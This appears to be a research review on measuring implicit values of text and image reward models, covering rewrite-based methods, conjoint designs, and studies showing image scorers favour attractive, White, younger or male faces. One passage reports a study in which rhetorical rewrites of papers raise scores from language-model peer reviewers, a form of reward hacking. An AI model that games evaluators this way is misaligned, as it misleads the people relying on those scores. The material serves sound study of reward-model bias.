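1. After a rewrite, the accidental features follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter switched the attribute.
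2. The accidental features add to the score without interacting with anything else, so that $r = f(W,Z) + g(\xi)$. (Both parts can also depend on the prompt.)

Let $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ be the accidental features after the first and second rewrites. For a response that has the attribute, the expected difference between the rewrites is

$$\big[f(1,Z)+\mathbb{E}\,g(\xi'')\big]-\big[f(0,Z)+\mathbb{E}\,g(\xi')\big] = f(1,Z)-f(0,Z).$$

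The first assumption makes the two averages of $g$ equal, so they cancel. The second ensures that what remains is also the effect in the original response, whatever its spelling.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter makes one kind of accidental change when adding the attribute and another when removing it. One response listed what a criminal justice degree is able to do for a student. When GPT-4o made the sentiment negative, it changed "able" to "unable", which reversed the claim. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive version. RATE would count the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as the value of positive sentiment, although much of it may come from the reversed claim. The assumption can also fail if the second rewrite polishes the text more than the first.

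For the second assumption, imagine a reward model that gives 0.5 for a friendly tone in well-spelled responses but only 0.1 in misspelled ones. If every original response is misspelled and the rewriter corrects the spelling, RATE returns 0.5, which is right for well-spelled text but five times the value in the original responses.

The assumptions are sufficient for the proof, and RATE may also work reasonably well when they hold only roughly. Reber and colleagues therefore tested it in cases where they could predict the answer.

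### RATE on test cases and on real reward models

In the film reviews, the single-rewrite estimate, like the raw comparison, moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words grew, while RATE stayed close to zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. Length should have little effect on how positive such a classifier rates a review. The test used eleven collections of about 9,000 film reviews each. Across the collections, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, and the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The estimated effect of length kept growing in the raw comparison. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, while RATE remained near zero throughout. In the last collection, short positive reviews and long negative reviews existed only as rewrites.

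In the third test, Reber and colleagues measured how much the reward model ArmoRM valued helpfulness, an attribute that should matter, in 5,148 responses. As they made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex, the estimate from the raw comparison rose, while RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant. This test is weaker than the other two because an estimate can stay constant and still be wrong.

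They then applied RATE to several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Raw comparisons gave much larger values than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. With one of the models, the company NCSOFT had tried to remove several biases from FsfairX, including its preference for long responses. By RATE's estimates, the value of length fell less than it did in the raw comparison, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

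Reber and colleagues conclude that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. A later paper, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), still found length effects in all five reward models it tested, although several newer models penalised long answers and the long versions came from a single rewrite.

GPT-4o was instructed to make each answer longer and change nothing else, so a small effect means only that this kind of lengthening adds little reward. Best-of-N sampling may still favour long answers if they tend to be better in other ways.

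### Rewriting in opposite directions

Another way to remove the effect of rewriting is to rewrite each original twice independently, once to strengthen the attribute and once to weaken it, and compare the two versions' scores. Any change the rewriter makes to both versions cancels out in the comparison.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to scientific papers. The scores came from language models acting as peer reviewers, not from reward models, but the measurement problem is the same. The researchers took 120 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each one along six dimensions, with instructions to preserve the methods and findings. They used five reviewers, with both a standard and a strict prompt. The table gives the average change in the overall assessment, in points.

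| The two versions | First version | Second version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasise or play down favourable comparisons | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Claim novelty assertively or cautiously | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Frame the scope broadly or narrowly | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 |
| Signpost the contributions or work them into the narrative | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Use formal or plain technical language | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 |
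| Use sophisticated or simple vocabulary and syntax | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 |

In the last three rows, both versions scored higher than the original. An analyst who tested only one version would conclude that the reviewers liked that style, whether it was plain technical language or formal language. The difference of 0.108 suggests a mild preference for formality, on top of some benefit from rewriting in either style.

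The result also depended on which model rewrote the responses. Under the standard prompt, the difference for favourable comparisons was 0.298 with GPT-5.5 and 0.630 with Opus 4.8. Both models had the same instructions, so Opus presumably made larger or different changes.

Papers that started with low scores tended to gain from rewriting, and papers that started with high scores tended to lose. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since an extreme score is partly luck. A reward model's scores aren't random in this way, but a response can still get an extreme score because of details in its wording that any rewrite would change. Editing a random sample is therefore safer than picking responses by their scores. This is another reason for caution about He and colleagues' test of explanations, which adds an attribute to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring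 one.

### Edits that flip a decision

An analyst may want to know why a reward model preferred one particular response to another, rather than what it values on average. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) investigate this in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* by making the preferred response worse on one attribute, or the rejected response better, and checking whether the preference reverses. They call the edited response a counterfactual if it does and a semifactual if it doesn't.

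They used 15 attributes, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each one, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in the two responses, then edited one of the responses around those words. This restriction kept the new version close to the original. On two datasets of short conversations, at least one edit to each response flipped the preference in 69% and 80% of comparisons. On a third dataset, with much longer responses, the figure was 33%. Random edits by GPT-4o did so in 22%, 21% and 4% of comparisons.

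In one example, the prompt was about betting on dog fights, and a small open-weight reward model correctly preferred the response that avoided giving advice. But its score for that response rose when GPT-4o added disrespectful language towards the user. Adding detailed tips on picking the winning dog raised its score for the bad response, in one version above the good response's score.

Two reward models can also agree for different reasons. In another example, both preferred a response that declined to give out private information about a phone number to one that tried to find the number's owner. Making the preferred response worse in any of five ways, including its assertiveness and relevance, reversed the first model's preference. Only edits to sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second model's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference had a more trustworthy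 basis.

They also compute a preference flip rate for each attribute, which is the share of comparisons that an edit to that attribute reverses. The flip rate depends partly on how close the scores in the dataset are, so it isn't an implicit value. If an edit lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 in every comparison, it reverses exactly the comparisons where that response led by less than 0.5. The flip rate is then 80% on a dataset where 80% of the pairs are that close and 20% on one where 20% are, although the attribute is worth the same in both. Flip rates can rank attributes within a dataset, but they can't give exchange rates.

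Each edit is a single rewrite, so it can accidentally change other attributes, and the instructions can make this problem worse. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reproduces a prompt for edits in Jiang and colleagues' style. The prompt requires the edited response to become better overall than its rival while changing only in the named attribute. If improving that attribute isn't enough to make the response better than its rival, the editor can meet the first requirement only by changing other attributes.

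### Varying several attributes at once

Editing one attribute at a time gives no direct information about how attributes combine. Suppose a reward model's average scores for four versions of the same answers are as follows:

| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Long | 1.3 | 2.1 |

A list adds 0.2 to the score of a short answer and 0.8 to the score of a long one. An analyst who added lists to a collection of mostly short answers would measure an average effect near 0.2 and miss the larger effect on long answers.

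A conjoint design, like the one in the hotel study, avoids this by varying all the attributes randomly and independently. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) brought these designs into political science to deal with a problem that also affects edited responses. An earlier experiment had changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin in a news article to see how ethnicity affected readers' attitudes. But readers may also have assumed differences in the immigrant's education, language and religion, and the experiment couldn't show which of these mattered. Stating each attribute separately in a survey and varying them independently lets analysts estimate the effect of each one.

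The usual summary is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes, with all the others held fixed and then averaged over. For a reward model, the score can take the place of the probability:

$$\text{AMCE}_j = \sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\big[\bar r(1,a)-\bar r(0,a)\big].$$

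Here $a$ is a combination of the other attributes, $\pi(a)$ is its weight, and $\bar r$ is the average score over prompts. In the table above, the effect of a list is 0.5 if short and long answers count equally.

The average component interaction effect measures how two attributes combine. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) describes it as the difference between one attribute's effects at two levels of another. In the table, it is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

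The weights matter whenever attributes interact. If 80% of the answers people see are long, the average effect of a list is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$ instead of 0.5. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2021) shows that the choice of weights can change a study's conclusion. An experiment with hypothetical candidates for the US Congress had found almost no effect of gender (−0.09 percentage points for women). It had weighted every combination of party, policies and background equally, including many that hardly exist in politics. When the paper weighted the combinations to match real members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

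Running a conjoint design on a reward model would be fairly simple. Take five attributes with two levels each:

- 100 or 300 words
- prose or a list
- a plain or a flattering tone
- a correct or an incorrect conclusion
- certain or hedged wording

Five attributes, each present or absent, have $2^5 = 32$ combinations. For each of 200 prompts, a language model would write all 32 versions from the same set of facts, and the reward model would score the resulting 6,400 responses. The value of a list is the average score of the 16 versions with a list minus the average score of the 16 without, averaged over prompts. Other comparisons of the same scores give the interactions and the exchange rates. Surveys of people usually can't be this thorough. In *From Prompts to Preferences*, Brauner (2026) limits surveys on his conjoint platform to six attributes because respondents tire quickly beyond that.

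Brauner's platform also shows how to produce the responses. A researcher writes a base prompt, the software adds a list of attribute levels to it, and a language model or image generator turns each combination into a short text or picture for people to compare. The platform saves every prompt and output because the same prompt may give a different result later.

Some combinations of attributes may be too strange to be useful. Hainmueller and colleagues, for instance, excluded profiles of immigrants with highly skilled jobs but no college education. An analyst of reward models might similarly rule out a 100-word response with ten section headings. Headings and length would then no longer vary independently, so the analyst could estimate the effect of ten headings only from longer responses.

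No published study appears to have run a conjoint design on a reward model's scores. Like the hotel study, the closest work gives conjoint tasks to chatbots. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) has language models and people rate the same short descriptions, whose attributes vary, and regresses the ratings on those attributes. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tests whether language models can replace human participants in conjoint experiments.

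In Li and colleagues' study, each of GPT-5.5's six rewrites in the first direction raised the average score by between 0.06 and 0.11 under the standard prompt. When GPT-5.5 made all six changes together, the gain was close to zero. The effects may not be additive, or GPT-5.5 may have made each change less thoroughly when it had six to make. So a conjoint design for reward models would need to check that a response with five requested attributes shows each one as clearly as a response with only one.

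### Attributes that can't change alone

Length and lists often occur together, but a writer can produce either without the other. Even a perfect rewriter, however, couldn't change only a response's helpfulness, because making a response more helpful means adding something it lacked, such as a missing step or a clearer explanation.

The rewrite instruction partly defines the attribute being measured. Reber and colleagues compare asking for a "more helpful" response with asking for one that is more helpful because it provides additional relevant information or clarification. The second instruction is more precise but covers a narrower attribute. The instruction also matters for length, because a rewriter can lengthen an answer by repeating points, adding examples or adding new facts. If these change the score by −0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, length has no single effect on the reward model's score. An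 analyst can report all three changes with the instructions that produced them.

The attribute may not make sense for some responses. One response to a question about folding clothes asked whether the user wanted them all the same size or perfectly square. It had no particular sentiment, so after two rewrites it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Another response, which called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup, had been labelled as negative. The positive rewrite scored 0.102, about the same as the original's 0.100, but the second rewrite called the soup disappointing and scored 0.051. RATE's difference of 0.052 therefore compares praise with disparagement, even though the original contained no disparagement.

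Social scientists who study the effects of texts call an attribute like this a latent treatment. The experimenter chooses which text a reader or reward model receives, but doesn't set the text's helpfulness or warmth, which have to be inferred from the words. Assigning texts at random makes the groups of readers comparable, but warm texts may still differ from cold ones in other ways, so the omitted-attribute formula and the need for overlap still apply.

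Sometimes a measurement should include the other changes that come with an edit. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make answers better or worse on one quality at a time, as training data for a more robust reward model. They define the ideal edit as one that changes the quality and whatever follows from it, and they accept that making an answer clearer may also change its length. Measuring with such edits gives the value of clarity together with its usual consequences, which may be what a developer wants to know, but it would be a poor estimate of the value of clarity at a fixed length.

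To keep the reward model from learning to value other changes that accompany an edit, Srivastava and colleagues also paired the same two answers with an unrelated question and trained the model to treat them as tied. An analyst could adapt this as a rough check. Suppose an edit meant to make an answer more relevant raises its score by 0.8 on the original question and by 0.5 on an unrelated one. Much of the gain then probably comes from length, layout or style, because neither version is relevant to the unrelated question. Reward models may score mismatched answers oddly, so subtracting 0.5 from 0.8 wouldn't reliably isolate the effect of relevance.

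### Checking the edits

Reading a sample of edits is the easiest check, and it often reveals basic failures. Reber and colleagues found that when a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to. A labeller who doesn't know which version is which can then check on a larger sample whether the target attribute changed.

Accidental changes are harder to spot by reading. Code can compare the two versions' length, formatting and spelling, and a language model can compare their factual claims. Li and colleagues used a program to check that citations, labels, code and other fixed parts of each paper were intact. They returned any violations to the rewriter and discarded papers it couldn't repair. If edits in one direction fail more often, discarding only the failed versions may leave the two groups with different sets of responses.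 Dropping both versions whenever either one fails avoids this.

The scores provide two further checks on the rewrites. If a rewriter changes only the target attribute, changing the attribute and then changing it back should return a response to roughly its original score. When Reber and colleagues did this with the sentiment of chatbot responses, the distribution of scores visibly shifted, so the single rewrites had changed more than sentiment. The analyst can also ask for a rewrite that leaves the attribute alone and use the average change in score to estimate the effect of rewriting itself.

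RATE needs a different check, because its errors can be large even if the rewriter's accidental changes are consistent. The analyst can resample the responses to make the target attribute increasingly correlated with another attribute, such as spelling or complexity, and repeat the estimate each time. If the estimate changes as the correlation increases, either the errors aren't cancelling or the target attribute's value depends on the other attribute.

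Finally, a second rewriter from another company should make the same edits. In both Li and colleagues' experiment and the search for biases in Skywork's reward model, scores changed by quite different amounts depending on the rewriter. If the two rewriters' edits produce different score changes, comparing their texts may show that they interpreted the attribute differently. A more specific instruction can then specify which interpretation to measure.

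## Measuring what image reward models value

Developers use image reward models to compare image generators, choose training pictures and train generators to make pictures that score higher. An analyst can study these models with the same methods used for text reward models, by comparing existing pictures, running regressions or editing one attribute at a time. But changing only the attractiveness of a face in a picture is much harder than changing only the bold type in a text response.

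### The main scorers

Most image scorers start from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that convert a picture and a text into two lists of numbers. Its developers trained it on captioned pictures, without human preference data, so that a picture's numbers would be close to those of its own caption. The closeness of the two lists serves as a score for how well a picture fits a prompt.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on about 584,000 human choices to make PickScore. The choices came from a website where people typed their own prompts, saw two pictures and picked the one they preferred. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss, counting a tie as half a win for each picture, so the gap between two PickScores converts directly into a predicted preference. With partial credit for ties, PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0%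 for other people judging the same pictures and 56.8% for guessing. When PickScore and CLIP disagreed, PickScore often chose the prettier picture, sometimes even though it followed the prompt less closely.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators instead. They rated each picture on its fit to the prompt, technical quality and harmlessness before ranking the pictures. The ImageReward model learned from 136,892 of the pairs these rankings produced.

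*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) trained the second version of the HPS scorer on a larger collection, about 798,000 choices between images that included photographs and pictures from nine generators. The developers of HPSv2.1, a later version, haven't released its training data. *HPSv3* (2025) added newer generators and more photographs. Its developers ran an aesthetic predictor on the photographs and kept the top 10% in each category, so the predictor's values may have passed into HPSv3's training data. MPS, from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), was trained on 918,315 choices that covered aesthetics, detail, fit to the prompt and overall preference separately.

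The LAION aesthetic predictor uses an image's CLIP embedding, without the prompt, to predict how highly people would rate the image from 1 to 10.

### Why images are harder

Code can count a response's headings, but an image file doesn't record a person's apparent age or the softness of the light. These attributes have to be labeled, and in a large collection the labels usually come from another neural network, which makes errors of its own. The numbers that represented images in Bajari and colleagues' price model were also unlabeled.

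It is also harder to change only one attribute of an image than of a text. Bolding a word doesn't change any other words, but making a face look older changes thousands of pixels in the skin, hair and eyes, and may change the expression too.

Prompts rarely mention the attributes that analysts care about most. "A photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's age, sex or race, but any picture that shows the doctor's face has to show some age. The value of youth is therefore always a comparison between two ages, unlike the value of a list, which a response can leave out. If an older doctor and a younger one fit the prompt equally well, any difference between their scores must come from something other than the prompt's explicit content.

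### Sorting pictures by their scores

LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, used its aesthetic predictor to select pictures from a collection of 5.86 billion. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on the selection. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined which pictures scored at least 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality. Among the roughly 1.2 billion pictures that had scored at least 4.5, those with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

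This comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the pictures. For example, pictures captioned "woman" may more often be posed portraits. It also groups pictures by their captions rather than by the people they show, and captions omit what their writers took for granted. Taylor and colleagues point out that this often includes whiteness.

They also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. The table covers some of the museum's departments.

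| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art, but add that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the pattern. The table suggests that this preference explains a lot of it, since European sculpture and decorative objects have almost the same median as the art of Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and the big gap is between European paintings and European objects. Separating culture from medium would require enough paintings from each culture.

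Their other art collection, WikiArt, is mostly paintings by Western artists, so it gives clearer evidence about subject and style. Landscapes, cityscapes and portraits made up 39% of the pictures but 73% of those that scored at least 6.5. Of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted city streets, 208 reached that cutoff, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

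The predictor's training has a flaw similar to comparing reward scores across prompts. About 60% of its training pictures came from a photography website where members voted on entries to themed contests. The votes are comparable only within a contest, and entries to contests with themes such as fear got lower scores. The developer trained the predictor on the average votes anyway, so it may have learned to give lower scores to grim subjects, however good the photograph.

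### Do people choose the more attractive face?

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single attribute. The researchers studied people first, because a reward model trained on human choices may pick up whatever influenced those choices.

The study's 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Some were told to rank by image fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Afterwards the participants rated every face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity on a scale from 0 to 100.

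The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so that differences between real and generated pictures couldn't affect it. For each participant, the researchers averaged how much more attractive the higher-ranked photograph was than the lower-ranked one. This average tended to be positive under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetics), and it was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). More trustworthy-looking faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

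These p-values show that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its strength. Participants rated the faces for attractiveness after ranking them, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive. The photographs also weren't matched for lighting or pose. Mannering and colleagues checked that none had the label "blurry", but photographs in which a face looks more attractive may also be better photographs.

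They then simulated a leaderboard. Public leaderboards rank image generators with Elo ratings, based on which of two pictures visitors prefer. From each set of four, the researchers took the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated one and used the participants' rankings to decide the winner. Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, 1,562 to 1,438. In Elo's formula a lead of 124 points means winning

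$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-124/400}} \approx 67\%$$

of comparisons. When the researchers paired the more attractive real faces with the less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points, or about 52% of comparisons. The gap in attractiveness was much smaller this time, at 10 points instead of 34.

The researchers say the simulation demonstrates a vulnerability and does not estimate how distorted real leaderboards are. Choosing faces by attractiveness may also have sorted the generated ones by image quality, because a face with a misshapen eye is probably both less attractive and a worse picture.

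### Sixteen thousand edited faces

To test the scorers themselves, Mannering and colleagues took 100 CelebA-HQ faces and edited 40 labelled attributes, such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive", one at a time. They used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from it. Moving the numbers in a particular direction strengthens an attribute, and moving them the opposite way weakens it. They edited each face four times per attribute, at random strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, which made 16,000 pictures. They then scored every picture with the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with the edit strengths.

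| Scorer | Strongest correlations |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | attractive 0.68, chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | attractive 0.64, young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | attractive 0.52, oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | attractive 0.49, pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34, bushy eyebrows 0.32 |
| LAION predictor | blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35, earrings 0.34 |
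| CLIP | heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33, lipstick −0.31 |

"Attractive" ranked first for four of the five scorers trained on human preferences, and fourth for the fifth, ImageReward, at 0.30. It wasn't in the top five for CLIP or the LAION predictor. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP, so most of their sensitivity to attractiveness probably came from preference training. ImageReward's figure may be lower because its annotators' instructions emphasised fidelity over personal taste, but it also differs from the others in its prompts, pictures and architecture.

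The design has the same advantage as rewriting a text in opposite directions. Every picture goes through the same editor, so flaws the editor adds to all of them can't produce a correlation. A correlation can still come from flaws that grow as an edit gets stronger in one direction.

A correlation isn't an implicit value, though. It also depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. Suppose two scorers both add one point for each unit of edit strength, but the average score varies between faces with a standard deviation of 0.3 for one scorer and 0.9 for the other. Edit strengths spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.29. Over all the faces together, the correlations would be

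$$\frac{0.29}{\sqrt{0.29^2+0.3^2}} \approx 0.69 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.29}{\sqrt{0.29^2+0.9^2}} \approx 0.31,$$

even though both scorers value the edit equally. Comparing each face only with its own edited versions, and reporting the change in score, would avoid this. Comparisons between attributes have a further problem, because an edit of 0.5 may change a face a lot for one attribute and hardly at all for another.

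When a language model wrote the caption for each picture, the correlations with "attractive" tended to fall but remained positive, except for ImageReward, whose correlation disappeared.

### What else does an "attractive" edit change?

The editor learned what "attractive" means from labelled photographs. If the labellers called young women attractive more often than older men, making a face more attractive will also tend to make it younger and more feminine, and may smooth the skin. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their edits change only attractiveness, although their printed examples show no severe side effects.

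Their main answer is to test real photographs. They used HPSv3 because it was the only one of the preference-trained scorers trained on a substantial share of real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the attractiveness labels in CelebA-HQ and people's beauty ratings of the faces in SCUT-FBP5500. This rules out flaws in the editing as the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate attractiveness from youth or makeup, because those may occur together in real photographs too.

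They also ran a LASSO regression of HPSv3's scores on all 40 CelebA-HQ labels. LASSO penalises the total size of the coefficients, and a stronger penalty forces more of them to zero. The coefficient for "attractive" reached zero only at a penalty of 0.63, while the next highest was 0.25, for wearing a hat. But when all the attributes are on the same scale, the last coefficient to reach zero belongs to the attribute with the strongest raw correlation with the score, so this result doesn't show that attractiveness would matter as much with age and makeup held fixed. LASSO also tends to keep one of several overlapping attributes and drop the others, and a general judgement such as "attractive" overlaps with many.

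The edits could provide a better test if people also rated the edited faces for age and attractiveness. In a made-up example, the "attractive" edit raises rated attractiveness by 1 point, makes the face look 6 years younger and raises the score by 0.42. The "young" edit raises attractiveness by 0.5, makes the face look 10 years younger and raises the score by 0.35. If the effects add up and nothing else changes, the value of a point of attractiveness, $v_A$, and of a year of youth, $v_Y$, satisfy

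$$v_A + 6v_Y = 0.42, \qquad 0.5v_A + 10v_Y = 0.35.$$

The solution is $v_A = 0.30$ and $v_Y = 0.02$, so 0.12 of the first edit's effect came from looking younger. If both edits changed age and attractiveness in the same proportion, the two equations would contain the same information and we couldn't separate the values. Estimating values for femininity and skin texture as well would take at least two more edits.

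Even this calculation gives the value of attractiveness at a fixed apparent age. People judge attractiveness partly from youth and skin, much as they judge a response's helpfulness partly from its clarity, so attractiveness may not have a single value "by itself".

In one printed example, the attributes are hard to separate. An attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, scored higher on all four scorers tested than an unattractive face from GPT-Image-2, a much newer generator. The attractive face had misshapen irises and overly smooth skin, while the unattractive one had no obvious flaws. PickScore gave the attractive face 20.52 and the other 20.03, which means a predicted preference of 62% for the attractive face. The scorers may have valued its features, its smooth skin or both.

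### Optimising faces and adjusting scores

Mannering and colleagues also fine-tuned two generators to optimise preference scores, one using HPSv2.1 and the other PickScore. Both produced faces with higher predicted attractiveness as training went on.

A further experiment used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged. An image generator turns random noise into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. ReNO adjusts the noise $\varepsilon$ step by step to raise the score $R$ of the picture that generator $G$ makes from prompt $p$:

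$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\big(G(\varepsilon,p),p\big).$$

For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the image generator PixArt-α produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 gave higher scores to faces that contradicted the prompt, so whatever raised their scores outweighed the mismatch with the prompt. The researchers trained the network that predicted attractiveness, and it agreed with CelebA's labels 81% of the time.

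Optimisation also changed the faces' apparent age and sex. In a test with three prompts and 300 faces, a classifier found that 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group looked younger. Because attractiveness, youth and femininity increased together, these results can't show which of them HPSv2.1 rewarded.

To remove the dependence on attractiveness, the researchers adjusted each score $S$ using the predicted attractiveness $A$:

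$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1.$$

They chose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to keep $\hat S$ close to $S$ while making it carry as little information about $A$ as possible. Across the 20 combinations of four scorers and five generators, the correlation between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the adjustment and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it, on pictures that the researchers hadn't used to set the adjustment. But the adjustment also removes credit for anything else that goes with predicted attractiveness. If a generator's more attractive faces also have fewer flaws, they lose some of the credit for that, much as style control on LMArena may remove credit for completeness.

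### Matched sets of people

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied race and gender with sets of pictures designed to match in everything else. One collection contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose, and two others show people at work or in everyday settings. For each scorer, collection and prompt, the researchers fitted the regression

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}) + e.$$

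The last coefficient measures how much the gap between men and women differs by race. Each regression covers a single prompt, so the arbitrary level of each prompt's scores can't distort this coefficient.

On average across the scorers, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were occupations. The scorers tended to score men's pictures higher for occupations that employ mostly men in the United States, and women's pictures higher for those that employ mostly women. Men's pictures also scored higher for a substantial number of occupations where most workers are women, but the reverse didn't happen. Gaps were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these were more direct evidence of the occupation.

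HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. Unlike the other two, it ranked pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. An average over all the prompts would partly hide this pattern, because the high and low rankings would offset each other.

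Abdel Magid and colleagues note that some pictures in the sets also differ unintentionally in earrings, facial hair or background. The scorers could also be responding to real differences in quality if the software that made the pictures drew some groups less well.

### Optimising pictures of people

The same researchers used ReNO to test whether optimisation changes the race or gender of the person in a picture. They needed starting pictures that showed people from different groups but came from prompts that didn't mention race or gender. They therefore searched for noise that made a generator draw, for example, a Black woman from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then optimised the noise against each scorer and classified the person's race and gender again.

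Of the pictures that started as non-White, the classifier labelled an average of 89.2% as White afterwards for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. For pictures of Black people alone, the share was over 80% for both HPS and ImageReward. People who started as White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, according to the classifier.

The generator could be partly responsible. Noise that produces a Black woman from a neutral prompt is unusual, and almost any large change to it might return the picture to the generator's default, which is often White. But a simple return to the default would also have happened when the researchers minimised the scores instead of maximising them. In those runs, non-White people mostly kept their original classification, and minimising HPS and ImageReward moved some others towards Black.

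Another experiment used full-body pictures with everyday prompts, such as a person eating a pizza. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the body showing bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Optimising for ImageReward or the LAION predictor produced a similar gap in flagged pictures with one of the three generators.

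These results depend heavily on automatic classifiers. The race classifier compares an image's CLIP embedding with average embeddings for photographs of real people who reported their race and gender. It measures resemblance to those photographs, and generated people have no self-reported race to check it against. Because HPS and PickScore are built on CLIP, optimisation could also change features that CLIP associates with White people more than a human viewer would notice. Having people label a sample of images from before and after optimisation would show how far the classifier can be trusted. The measure of bare skin comes from a separate program that outlines skin and clothing, so the finding about sexualisation doesn't depend on a single classifier.

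### From human choices to generated videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender preferences from people's choices to scorers and then to videos. When one picture showed a man and the other showed a woman doing the same activity, annotators in the HPSv2 dataset more often preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's dataset, they more often preferred the woman for 11 of 18, though 18 coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about a quarter of the time.

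Next, they generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities and scored them with prompts that didn't mention gender. They then used each scorer to fine-tune a video generator and counted the men and women in its videos. The table gives the average difference between men's and women's scores in standard deviations, where a positive number means the pictures of men scored higher. The last column gives the share of videos showing men, converted from their measure of gender balance.

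| Scorer | Men's score minus women's | Videos showing men after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
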